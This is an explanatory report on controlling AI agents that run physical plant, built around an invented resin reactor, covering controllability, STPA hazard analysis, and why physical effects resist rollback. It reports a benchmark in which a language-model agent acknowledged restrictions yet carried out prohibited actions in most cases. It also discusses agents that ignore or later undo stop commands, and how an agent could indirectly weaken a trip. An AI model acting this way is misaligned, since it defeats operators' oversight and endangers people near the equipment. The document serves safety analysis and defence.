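# Controlling AI systems that operate physical equipment: intervention contracts and irreversible effects

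## How an AI system comes to operate equipment, and what controlling it means

An AI system operates physical equipment when its output changes what a machine does, such as how far a valve opens, how fast a pump turns or where a robot's arm goes next. Such systems now run parts of chemical plants, gas plants and data centres. The people responsible for them need a way to intervene. An intervention is any act by a person or an automatic safeguard that limits, redirects, takes over or stops what the AI system is making the equipment do. Switching off the software is usually easier than stopping its physical effects, because heat, flow and motion already under way do not end when the program does.

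An intervention contract is a written statement that, under stated conditions, a specific intervention will bring the equipment to a specific safe state within a stated time. It also gives the probability that the intervention will fail and any effects that will remain afterwards. It sets out engineering assumptions and guarantees, and is not a commercial agreement.

### From the model to the process and back

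The example throughout is an invented plant where an AI agent, a program that lets an AI model choose and carry out actions by itself, runs a batch reactor. The reactor is a closed, stirred vessel that makes resin by a reaction that gives off heat. The agent sets the raw material feed, the cooling and the stirrer speed. The normal temperature is 80 °C. At 95 °C an automatic trip closes the feed and injects an inhibitor, a chemical that stops the reaction and also ruins the batch. Above 110 °C the inhibitor no longer works in time.

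Suppose the agent raises the feed. The model produces only text or numbers, such as a line requesting that the feed valve open wider. The program that runs the model reads this line, checks its form and turns it into a message for the plant's control system. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for AI control of liquid cooling in data centres, describes the same step in its deployment plan, where the agent receives live data from the facility's control system and sends validated actions to the hardware controllers over BACnet or Modbus, two standard industrial protocols. Models can also be linked more tightly to the equipment. According to Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production*, from November 2026, AI models on computers near the machine can connect to Siemens controllers in real time, for uses such as motion control.

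The industrial controller is a rugged computer that repeats a fixed program, typically many times a second. It stores the new valve position and sends a signal to the actuator, the motor or air-driven piston that moves the valve. More raw material flows in, the reaction releases more heat, and the temperature rises. A sensor in the vessel turns the temperature into a signal, the controller records it, and the program passes the reading to the model for its next decision.

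*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic systems, describes the same loop and points out that a task is complete only when its physical effects have happened, however plausible the sequence of actions looked. Its example is a gripper that closes without securing the cup. Likewise, a "feed valve opened" entry in the reactor's log records a command and is not evidence that the valve moved, much less that the temperature is what the agent's next decision assumes.

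The return path is a weak point. Researchers at the Swedish institute RISE had AI agents monitor a simulated timber-drying kiln, diagnose faults and request measures within preset limits while a moisture sensor gradually drifted from the true value. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* reports that none of the tested models identified the fault, and the simulated timber was damaged without an alarm going off. One simulated kiln does not give a failure rate for industry, but the same problem could easily occur in other equipment. If the reactor's temperature sensor reads 5 °C low, the agent holds the vessel at 85 °C while the display shows 80. If the trip relies on the same sensor, it acts at a true 100 °C, which reduces the margin below 110 °C from 15 degrees to 10.

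### Advice, targets, valves and code

Plants differ in how much of this chain they hand to the AI. In the most cautious arrangement, the AI only gives advice. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, uses AI-based process models in live operations at Marl and Antwerp. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that the models draw on more than a million pre-calculated simulations to recommend operating conditions within seconds. Under the company's published method, operators review the recommendations before they adjust anything. In one distillation process, daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after the company introduced a dashboard based on such a model.

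An AI can also set targets for a conventional controller, which then operates the equipment. Phaidra (2026), which sells AI control for data centres, describes an agent at the cloud provider CoreWeave that reads how much power the computer racks draw and sends target values, or setpoints, to the unit that distributes coolant. The company says this cuts the effective response delay from between three and five minutes to under ten seconds. People cannot approve each command at that pace, so they have to intervene on the agent as a whole or on the limits around it. Keeping the conventional control system in place also provides a fallback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts earlier live experiments on the cooling plant of two commercial buildings, where the agent recommended setpoints to the existing controllers and handed control back to the plant's ordinary rule-based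 sequence whenever it had no safe action available.

Some AI systems go further and command actuators directly. At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese rubber maker, an AI operates two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene. The control-system maker Yokogawa built it with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to improve a score. The AI trained first on a simulator of the plant, then ran the valves for 35 days in early 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after a field test of almost a year, and Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes it as an ordinary part of operations. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several similar agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and that they are connected to the existing control system to use its safety functions.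 In buildings, *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a deployed system in which a learning agent determines every five minutes what each chilled-water valve should do.

The staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa they were not worried, because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could stop the AI and go back to normal operation. This is reasonable, but the conventional controls had never managed those two valves, and in normal operation operators had moved them by hand. The fallback therefore works only as long as operators keep that skill. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose these manual skills. Some operators were also unsure whether they were allowed to intervene.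 During the 35 days, several telephoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of.

Finally, an AI can write the program that the industrial controller runs. The Eigen Engineering Agent from Siemens writes control software and configures devices, and Siemens (2026) reports that more than 100 companies in 19 countries use it. At the launch in April 2026, Siemens said the agent checks its own output and repeats the work until it is ready for an engineer to review. The code may run for years after the AI session has closed, so stopping the AI changes nothing in the plant. To correct a fault, someone has to find the faulty logic and replace it.

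The invented reactor is like Yokkaichi in that its agent sets the feed, cooling and stirrer itself. Such direct control is not yet typical. TechTarget observes that most industrial agents today coordinate work and recommend actions, and *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) finds very few studies of real deployments in its field. Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC places large language models mainly in business networks, away from the machinery, and advises that they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

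But a system can easily move from one of these arrangements to another, because the arrangement depends almost entirely on how the plant connects the model. At Yokkaichi the operators began by typing the AI's values into the control system by hand. Evonik is developing automatic transfer of its models' results to the plant's controls. *LC-Opt* proposes a "shadow mode" in which the agent computes decisions on live data and the software only logs them. A single change of permission can let a system that only gave advice operate the equipment, and a safety assessment that relied on a person reviewing each recommendation then no longer applies.

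### Three meanings of controllability

Engineers, standards bodies and AI researchers all use the word "controllability", and they do not mean the same thing by it.

In control theory, controllability is a mathematical property of the process. The state of the process is a list of n numbers, x, and the inputs are u. Near a working point, the behaviour is roughly linear and follows dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where the matrix A describes how the state changes by itself and B describes how the inputs change it. The process is controllable if some choice of inputs takes it from any state to any other in finite time. Rudolf Kalman's test, from around 1960, places the blocks B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side in one matrix. The process is controllable exactly when that matrix has rank n.

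Suppose the reactor's only state is its temperature T and its only input is cooling. Its heat balance is then C·dT/dt = R(T) − K, where C is the heat capacity of the contents, R(T) is the heat the reaction releases per second and K is the heat the cooling removes per second. Linearising around 80 °C gives B = −1/C, which is not zero, so the reactor passes the controllability test. But the test assumes that K can take any value, while a real cooling jacket has a maximum. That maximum rises roughly linearly with the vessel's temperature, whereas R(T) rises roughly exponentially. A reactor that passes the test at 80 °C can therefore have a higher temperature beyond which R(T) exceeds the most the jacket can remove, and T keeps rising whatever the cooling command.

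ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. A controller is an authorised human or another external agent. Controllers act through control points, the parts of the interface where they can apply a control, such as a software function, a physical switch or a subsystem that receives signals. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The specification notes that this handover does not itself apply any control. For example, when an operator takes over a reactor's valves from an AI agent, the handover does not by itself cool the vessel.

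ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state counts as unsafe, including uncertain ones. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions, for instance because communication has broken down. The definition of a safe state doesn't specify how long the state must remain safe, which is awkward for equipment because a hot vessel with its feed closed may be safe only while the cooling water lasts. For physical plant, it seems better to call a state safe if it is not harmful and does not lead to harm when left alone for a stated time.

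The specification also gives two conditions for controllability: the system can represent its state to the controller, and it can accept and execute the controller's instructions. The drifting sensor in the RISE trial would cause the system to fail the first condition without anyone noticing.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, start from agents built on language models. They call a system controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it stays useful when there are no such signals. They require five properties. Authority means that higher-priority signals override the agent's task. Interruptibility means that a stop arrives in time and also blocks other routes to the same end. Runtime enforceability means that control is enforced during operation instead of depending on training. Persistence means that a restriction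 still holds many steps later. Auditability means that people can use the records to inspect what happened.

The evidence comes from a benchmark of 900 high-risk tasks, each with an objective, a control condition and a restricted behaviour. An agent running on GPT-5.2 with no added safeguards went ahead with the restricted behaviour in 63% of cases. Two sets of add-on safeguards reduced this only to 58% and 59%. In many of the failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added some cautionary language and continued towards the prohibited goal.

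Li and colleagues generated the candidate tasks with adversarial prompting methods, so 63% is a rate under pressure, not in ordinary work. The tasks involve computer systems, not physical equipment, and GPT-5.2 is no longer a recent model. More importantly, the agent received the control condition as part of the task's text. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent defers to a written instruction, and does not test a switch that cuts the agent off from the equipment. The result is still a good reason not to make a message to the agent the only way of stopping the reactor's feed.

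A system can meet one of the three definitions of controllability and fail another. A reactor with ample cooling but no manual override is controllable in Kalman's sense but not in ISO/IEC's. An agent that obeys a stop and reopens the feed ten minutes later has accepted and executed the instruction, but it lacks the persistence that Li and colleagues require. An agent may also comply fully through working control points when the vessel is already too hot for anyone to cool. A plant therefore needs a combined definition, in which controllability is the degree to which an authorised person or device can change the behaviour of the AI system and its equipment in time to matter.

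### A stopped program, a halted machine and a harmless outcome

Suppose the reactor is at 90 °C and rising, with the feed valve wide open, when an operator ends the agent's program. This prevents new commands, but the industrial controller still holds the last valve position it received. Raw material keeps flowing in unless an engineer has programmed the controller to respond when the agent stops sending commands.

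Suppose instead that the operator halts the machinery by closing the feed and switching off the pumps and stirrer. The vessel may then be in a worse condition than before, because the raw material already inside keeps reacting. Without the cooling pump and the stirrer, less of the heat gets out, and an inhibitor injected into the still liquid spreads poorly. A halt can also do damage elsewhere, since, as Elektroniktidningen notes, stopping one machine can have consequences for other parts of a production process.

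Whether an outcome is harmless depends on the temperature, the vessel and the people near it, and preventing harm may require some equipment to keep running. For example, closing the feed while the cooling and the stirrer run at full power could prevent harm without halting the whole machine. A harmless outcome can still involve a loss. If the trip acts at 95 °C and the inhibitor works, nobody is hurt but the batch is lost. ISO/IEC acknowledges in its specification that not every change to a system's surroundings, or to the objects it works on, can be reversed, and it singles out material processing and manufacturing as domains where this calls for care. At 111 °C, the same trip can close the same valve and inject the same inhibitor, with every device working as designed, and the reaction will still continue.

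## Listing the commands that could cause harm

An assessment starts with a list of the commands that could cause harm, because people can only plan interventions against commands they have thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a common method for making this list. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) presents it as a way to find accidents that arise from how the parts of a system interact, including accidents in which no part has failed. The method suits AI systems because an agent can send a harmful command while its software, the controller and the valves all work as designed.

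### From losses to unsafe commands

The analysts first name the losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned would not accept. For the reactor, take injury to people and damage to the vessel. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The reactor has at least two:

- H1: the contents are hotter than 110 °C.
- H2: the contents are reacting, and the inhibitor could not spread through them in time.

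Analysts who wrote down only H1 would look for commands that add heat or reduce cooling, and could easily overlook a command that weakens the trip.

Next the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. At the reactor, the operators start, stop and restrict the agent, which commands the valves and motors through the industrial controller. The trip is separate from this chain but acts on the same vessel. Temperature, valve positions and stirrer speed return as feedback. The diagram alone sometimes exposes a fault, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to one device. Here both the agent and the trip can move the feed valve, so the analysts have to establish which one prevails. The diagram also shows that no sensor measures how well the contents are mixed.

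The analysts then ask of each command how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas use four categories: the command is missing, it is given when it should not be, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong time. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, split these into six, which are easier to work through. For the reactor's agent, the answers look like this:

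| The command is | Feed | Cooling | Stirrer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No cut as the temperature climbs | No increase as the reaction speeds up | No restart after a stop |
| Wrong | Raised with cooling already at its maximum | Reduced while much raw material is unreacted | Too slow for the inhibitor to spread |
| Mistimed | Cut after the reaction has outrun the cooling | Increased after the same point | Restarted late, into a layer of unmixed raw material |
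| Out of order | Opened before the stirrer runs | Reduced before the feed closes | Stopped before the reaction ends |
| Held too long | Continued after the reaction has slowed | Full cooling until unreacted material builds up | Slow speed kept on into the main reaction |
| Cut short | Neither hazard; the batch may be poor | Ended when the feed closes, with the contents still reacting | Ended before the inhibitor has spread |

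Each cell is shorthand for a full entry, which names the controller, the type of error, the command, the circumstances and the hazard, as in "The agent sets the stirrer below the minimum mixing speed while the contents are reacting [H2]." The circumstances must be the true state of the vessel, not what the agent believes about it. The entry can then be rewritten as a constraint: the agent must not set the stirrer below that speed while the contents are reacting. Somebody still has to measure the minimum speed. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" where their own examples lack a number, which is better than a guess that later readers mistake for a measurement.

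### The stirrer

An ordinary command to slow a reactor's stirrer can disable the trip that injects inhibitor to stop the reaction. The inhibitor works only where it reaches, and if the stirrer is too slow, it stays near the injection point while the rest of the vessel keeps reacting. An agent with a target for saving electricity might slow the stirrer perhaps an hour before the trip is needed, and the displayed temperature would hardly change. The reactor's intervention contract therefore has to include a minimum stirrer speed.

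Leveson and Thomas keep a command on the list even if a safeguard should catch its effects, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may not work. In one of their examples, a brake command has no effect because an earlier command put the aircraft's wheel brakes into another mode. In another, from 2013, valves that should have helped clear smoke from an aircraft had no power because the battery fault that caused the smoke had also shut down their supply.

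The stirrer also shows how STPA differs from component-by-component analysis, which usually takes the form of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, analysts ask how each part can fail and what would follow. This would find a broken stirrer motor, but it has no natural place for a working motor that turns slowly on command, because no part has failed. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants who used STPA on safety-critical software were on average 12% more effective than those who used FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer. The extra time is hard to reconcile with Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA is much cheaper than the older methods.

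Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside an AI company. They set aside FMEA and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers go through a plant section by section and ask what happens if a flow or temperature departs from its intended value. They set HAZOP aside because it needs sections with a clear design intent. That objection is fair for software, but a reactor has such sections. A chemical plant should probably keep its HAZOP and FMEA, and add STPA for the commands the agent can send.

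### Control points and what the agent can reach

The analysts use the same drawing to list the control points, which are the places where a person or device could block, change or replace a signal or a flow. They find them by following the path from the agent to the vessel and back. For each control point, they record who can act there, what the control point needs to work, and whether the agent can reach it.

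| Control point | Possible intervention | Can the agent reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | Pause or end it | Yes, if its account can restart programs |
| Program that passes on its commands | Block or limit commands | Yes, if it can edit the settings |
| Industrial controller | Cap the feed, switch to manual | Yes, if it can load control code |
| Temperature sensor | Recalibrate it, compare it with another | Yes, if it can change the calibration |
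| Hand valve on the feed | Close it | No |
| Trip at 95 °C | Close the feed, inject the inhibitor | Not through software, but through the stirrer |

A review of passwords and permissions would get the last row wrong, because an agent can reach a control point even without permission to change it. The agent can affect something the control point depends on, such as a shared sensor or power supply, or change the physical conditions in which the control point works. The analysts should also fill in the last column from the accounts and network connections the agent actually has, because the design documents record only what somebody intended.

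Carlucci and colleagues treat excess permissions as a hazard in their own right and require that an agent hold only the permissions its current task needs. They also pieced together a typical developer's controls from public documents. The documents named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody with the authority to reduce it. For every command that lets someone widen the agent's permissions, the plant's inventory should therefore include one that lets someone narrow them.

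### Permitted commands that add up

A list of single commands can miss harm that builds up over several of them. Suppose the plant allows the agent to run the vessel anywhere between 70 and 85 °C. The agent cools it to 70 °C and leaves the feed at a permitted rate. The reaction slows, so unreacted raw material collects in the vessel. Later the agent reduces the cooling to return to 80 °C, which is also permitted. As the contents warm up, the accumulated material reacts all at once.

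A simple heat balance shows the danger. Let m be the mass of unreacted raw material, q the heat that each kilogram releases and C, as before, the heat capacity of the contents. If everything reacted with no cooling, the vessel would reach

T + qm/C.

At 80 °C, the contents stay below 110 °C only if the unreacted material could heat them by less than 30 degrees. If the agent has let enough build up to heat them by 45 degrees, a vessel at 70 °C could reach 115 °C. Until that material reacted, the display would show a reactor cooler than usual, and every command would have been within its limits.

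Checking every sequence is impractical. If the agent can only raise or lower each of its three settings, it has six possible moves, and there are already 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences of five. Writing the constraint on the state that the commands produce, here qm/C, and checking each new command against it is much easier. STPA allows for this because the circumstances in an entry can include earlier actions, but the analysts have to think of the accumulation. Carlucci and colleagues describe the same weakness in software, where reviewers assess each change to the code but nobody assesses the combined effect of changes to the system's restrictions.

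### People who act on false readings

Operators send commands too, and Leveson and Thomas ask the same questions about those commands as about software commands. An operator might reopen the feed too early, or fail to stop the agent, because the display is wrong. The display can be wrong even when the sensor works. For example, when an aircraft's wheels lock during braking, the wheel-speed sensor correctly reports zero although the aircraft is still moving.

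Similarly, in a poorly stirred reactor, a sensor near the cooling jacket can correctly report 80 °C while the middle is much hotter. Slow stirring makes the trip less effective and also keeps the sensor from detecting the temperature rise that should trigger it. An operator who reopens the feed because the sensor reads 80 °C is following the procedure.

The agent may also write the shift summaries and sort the alarms. Carlucci and colleagues consider it a hazard when only automated components filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person, and they require access to the unfiltered data. The analysts should therefore list the agent's messages along with its valve commands. If the operators normally follow the agent's recommendations, a message such as "Contents stable, feed can resume" works much like a command, so a system that only gives advice also needs a list.

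### What STPA has found in AI systems

The published applications are recent, and few of them involve physical equipment. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to a simulated drone controller trained by reinforcement learning. Such a controller turns sensor readings directly into actions, so it contains no separate "avoid the obstacle" command to examine. The researchers divided the flight into phases, treated obstacle avoidance as if it were one command, and tested it at different wind speeds. The success rate was 100% in calm air, 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. Most failures at 9 metres per second came from reactions that were too weak or too strong. They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second. That limit seems generous, because one attempt in twenty failed at that speed, but the tests did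 replace a vague table entry with a measured limit.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of AI-related causes of loss of control that analysts can use as prompts. One entry describes an AI system that obeys a stop command only when this does not interfere with its own goals. The table covers people controlling a system that contains AI, but not cases where an AI is the controller. At the reactor, it would help analysts examine the operators' commands to the agent, but not the agent's commands to the vessel.

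In the coding-agent study, Carlucci and colleagues identified eight hazards and highlighted a stop command that arrives after the agent has produced harmful output. A slow approval procedure or a delayed alert could cause this even if no part fails. The remedy depends on how much time is available, which must be analyzed separately. The researchers worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of these hazards occurs in practice.

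Language models make the listing cheaper. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse a web application that recommends hiking trails. They obtained 1,159 hazards from 145 losses for under two dollars, then merged the hazards into 50 with human supervision. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a program creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe command or a reason why none applies. Five models analysed an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone landing system this way, and their averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe commands per system. A longer list may contain more real hazards or just more repetition, so the count alone doesn't show which model did better.

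The models are weaker at finding everything that belongs in the drawing. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), a model extracts the control-related components from a document, and a conventional program then combines them with their possible unsafe actions. The share of correct items found levelled off at about 92%, and asking again mostly added false ones. A missed component matters because all its unsafe commands are then missing from the list too.

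Plant drawings could help identify these commands. In *Industrial AI Agents Beyond RAG*, Yoshimura and Nonaka (2026) describe a Hitachi system that converts the drawings into a control structure. It found 90% of the causes and remedies that experts named for equipment faults, against 67% for a version without the drawings. However, the system was diagnosing faults after a failure, and Yoshimura and Nonaka warn that old drawings often have inconsistent notation and missing information. People still have to check the results, since *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) cites earlier work that found the output of language models unreliable without human intervention.

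### Whether the list can be complete

The main criticism of STPA is that nobody can show that the list is complete. Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique can guarantee this, and Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their own version of STPA can't. The result also depends on how much detail the analysts include when they model the system. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a more detailed control structure revealed hazards that ordinary STPA had missed, but it also made the analysis longer and more complex. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would plausibly draw different structures and find different hazards.

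Leveson and Thomas reply that their four categories are "provably complete". This is logically plausible, because a command is either given or not, and a given command can be wrong only in whether it suits the circumstances, when it comes or how long it lasts. But the proof covers only the kinds of error. The list of circumstances has no natural end, and analysts may leave a controller out of their diagram. For example, they could fill in every cell of the stirrer's column without thinking of the inhibitor.

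A better reply is that the structure lets other people look for gaps. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives this as one aim of a more formal procedure for the last step, in which analysts work out how each hazard could come about. In Carlucci and colleagues' summary, the procedure covers four cases. A controller can send the wrong command despite correct feedback, or because the feedback is wrong. A correct command can also fail to reach the process, or reach it without having the expected effect. A reviewer who applies the last case to the trip has to ask what would stop the inhibitor from working once it is in the vessel, and so has to consider the stirrer.

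Analysts can also check their list against operating experience. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes that analysts identified with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime. A plant can do this with its near misses, and any that the list didn't contain show where the analysts should look again.

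## Sorting physical effects by what can be undone

Once a plant has a list of dangerous commands, the analysts need to know which of those commands' effects can be undone. Software engineers usually rely on rollback, which restores a system to an earlier recorded state. Rollback comes from databases, and database researchers noticed early on that it fails when a program operates equipment.

### Rollback and compensation in databases

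A database groups changes into transactions, each of which either happens completely or has no effect. *The Transaction Concept* (Jim Gray, 1981) divides the actions inside a transaction into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as changing an account balance, can be undone, and the system must undo them if the transaction fails. Real actions cannot be undone, and Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

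The system logs the old and new values for each protected action, and undoes the action by writing the old value back. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Theseus could follow the string back out, but doing so could not undo everything he had done inside, such as killing the Minotaur.

Gray's remedy for real actions is to delay them. The system records each action and carries it out only when the transaction commits, meaning its outcome is final. A cash machine can work this way because it can check the account before it pays out. A reactor mostly can't, because the agent has to see how the vessel responds to one change in the feed before it can choose the next. A batch therefore consists of hundreds of real actions that the plant can't postpone to the end.

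If a committed transaction turns out to be wrong, someone has to run a further one to make up for it, known as a compensating transaction. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, used this to break up jobs that last hours or days. A saga is a series of transactions T₁ to Tₙ, with a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each step that may need one. If the job fails after step j and cannot continue, the system runs

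T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

The paper "Sagas" gives the example of a customer who books seats on several flights. To cancel one, the system subtracts one from the current number of reservations. It cannot write back the earlier number, because other people have booked in the meantime. Compensating for an action therefore need not restore the earlier state. Similarly, returning a reactor's feed valve to its position of ten minutes ago may be wrong if the vessel has since become hotter.

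Compensation also has to work when it is needed. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that the code for it must survive a crash. Similarly, the reactor needs a full inhibitor tank and a working stirrer. According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990), a compensation must run to completion once someone has decided to start it. This rule makes sense for the inhibitor too, since half a dose might only slow the reaction.

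Some actions, such as firing a missile, have no adequate compensation. In *Jim Gray at IBM*, Gray's former colleague Bruce Lindsay suggests that if the software has fired one, the compensation could be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies".

### Why a drilled hole has no rollback

Suppose a robot drills a hole in the wrong place in a steel plate. The log contains the exact position, depth and speed, and the control program can run the whole movement backwards, but doing so only withdraws the drill and leaves the hole in the plate.

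Rollback requires a record of the earlier state and a way to return the system to it. A database change can be undone because only the old value has to be restored, and a disk can store that value as easily as the new one. After a drill cuts into a plate, the record of the plate's earlier state is still perfect, but no command to the drill can turn the metal chips back into plate.

A welder could fill the hole, but this is compensation, because the weld and the heated steel around it differ from the original plate. The difference hardly matters on a cable bracket, but it might mean scrapping the part if the hole is in the wall of a pressure vessel.

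Even when equipment can return to an earlier state, it may do so much more slowly than it left. For example, a tank that a heater warms in ten minutes might take hours to cool. Returning to the earlier state is a separate control problem with its own actuator limits.

### What remains after the command ends

Seven kinds of physical effect commonly outlast the command that caused them, and analysts can use them as a checklist.

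Released energy spreads into the surroundings as heat and motion, and ordinary equipment cannot collect it again, so restoring a reactor's cooling after an explosion cannot reverse the release. In 2007 a batch reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida lost its cooling, the reaction ran out of control, and the explosion killed four people.

A chemical change may have no practical reverse reaction. Many resins, for example, cure into a single network of linked molecules that chars instead of melting when heated. If the resin sets inside the reactor, workers may have to cut it out.

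Consumed material matters most when it is part of a safeguard. Injecting the inhibitor empties the trip's tank, and the reactor has no working trip until someone refills the tank. A rupture disc, a thin metal sheet that bursts to relieve pressure, also works only once. Resetting the alarm on the operator's screen does not refill the tank or replace the disc.

Fatigue and wear accumulate from movements that are harmless individually. Each load cycle can lengthen small cracks in a part, and the cracks do not heal when the load ends. Engineers often estimate the damage with Miner's rule,

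D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …,

where nᵢ is the number of cycles of a given size so far and Nᵢ is the number of that size that would break the part. They expect failure when D is near 1. Suppose a weld in the reactor's cooling jacket survives 20,000 switches between low and full cooling. At one switch a day it lasts 55 years, but an agent that switches every ten minutes uses it up in 139 days. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines jet with almost 90,000 flights behind it lost part of its cabin roof in the air, after repeated pressurisation had cracked the joints.

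Contamination is hard to reverse because substances mix on their own, while separating them takes work and becomes harder as they spread. In 1988, a lorry driver tipped 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate into the wrong tank at a waterworks in Cornwall, and it entered the drinking water of up to 20,000 people. Closing a valve after such a mistake only prevents more of the chemical from entering the pipes.

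Injury can happen faster than anyone could react. Water at 60 °C can burn skin seriously in about five seconds. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses. In some cases the machine paused itself and displayed an error message, but the patient had already absorbed the radiation.

Stopping some processes for too long can itself cause damage. An aluminium smelter needs a constant electric current to keep its metal molten, and after some hours without power the metal freezes in the cells. This happened at the Portland smelter in Australia in December 2016, and restoring production took months.

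### When restoring the software causes the danger

Rolling back software can also be dangerous, because the restored program acts on a plant that has changed since the program's state was saved. Suppose the agent's software crashes at 14:30 and restarts from a copy saved at 14:00. In between, the reactor received 60 kg of raw material that the copy does not record. According to the agent's outdated record, the batch is 60 kg short, so it adds the same amount again.

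If every 10 kg can heat the contents by 4 degrees, the second 60 kg raises the peak temperature without cooling, given by T + qm/C in the earlier heat balance, by 24 degrees, for example from 90 °C to 114 °C. The saved copy correctly describes the vessel as it was half an hour earlier.

Databases avoid such repeats because, as Gray explains, every undo or redo operation first checks a version or sequence number and does nothing if the change has already happened. A pump has no version number, so the command "add 60 kg" adds 60 kg each time, whereas "fill until the scale reads 300 kg" can be repeated without harm if the scale is right. Gray also found it unclear how databases that keep every past version of their contents could represent commands to real devices as versions, and gave the rods of a nuclear reactor as an example.

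The same mistake can take other forms. If the trip acted at 14:20, the restored software has no record that the vessel contains inhibitor. The agent might keep feeding in raw material, which would build up unreacted until the inhibitor was used up or too diluted to work. Similarly, a robot whose software has lost the record that its gripper is holding a load might open the gripper and drop it.

After a restart, an operator or a separate program should compare the restored record with the current scale readings, valve positions and temperatures before the agent sends any command. Quantities that only increase, such as the total feed or the number of load cycles, belong in a separate record that a restore does not overwrite, because rolling them back would make the equipment look newer than it is.

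### Reversible to what state, by when and at what cost

Whether an effect is reversible depends on which state people want back, by when, how exactly and at what cost. Let x* be the desired state, D the deadline, ε the tolerance and M the most that anyone is prepared to spend. An effect is reversible if some available series of actions u brings the system to a state x(D) such that

distance(x(D), x*) ≤ ε and cost(u) ≤ M.

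If no such series exists but people would accept a substitute, such as a new batch for a spoiled one, the effect is compensable. If nothing can reverse or compensate for it within the time and cost that matter, it is irreversible.

All four choices affect whether an effect counts as reversible. Cooling can return the vessel to 80 °C but cannot restore the earlier composition of its contents, so the distance has to cover every variable that matters. A blockage that takes a day to clear from a pipe is reversible if the plant can wait a week, but not if the vessel needs cooling within the hour. With a tolerance of zero, nothing a machine does is reversible, because even moving a valve wears its seal a little. In *Compensable transactions*, the computer scientist Tony Hoare says a failed action need only restore "an acceptable approximation" of the initial state, including the relevant parts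 of the real world.

A single command can also become harder to reverse over time. Suppose the agent opens the reactor's feed valve wide, and the extra material raises the uncooled peak by 2 degrees a minute, net of what the cooling removes. The figures are invented, and the last row assumes that the trip has failed.

| Time since the command | Actual temperature | Peak without cooling | What can still be done | Result |
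|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 80 °C | 90 °C | Close the valve while the extra material is still in the pipe | Reversible |
| 5 minutes | 82 °C | 100 °C | Close the valve and feed less later | Compensable, with a good batch |
| 15 minutes | 88 °C | 120 °C | Close the valve and keep cooling and stirring | Compensable while the cooling works |
| 20 minutes | 95 °C | 130 °C | Inject the inhibitor | Compensable, with the batch lost |
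| 25 minutes | Over 110 °C | 140 °C | Nothing that stops the reaction in time | Irreversible |

The peak passes 110 °C after ten minutes. Until then, closing the valve is enough even if the cooling fails completely. After that, the plant depends on its cooling or its inhibitor. The temperature has risen by only a few degrees at that point, so someone watching only the temperature would probably notice nothing unusual.

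Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, make the same point about software that relies on fallible predictions. A safety mechanism can act only while the signal it needs is available and the action is still reversible. For the reactor, a calculated peak temperature would be a much earlier signal than the measured temperature, but calculating it requires a good estimate of how much material is still unreacted.

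### Sorting the reactor's commands

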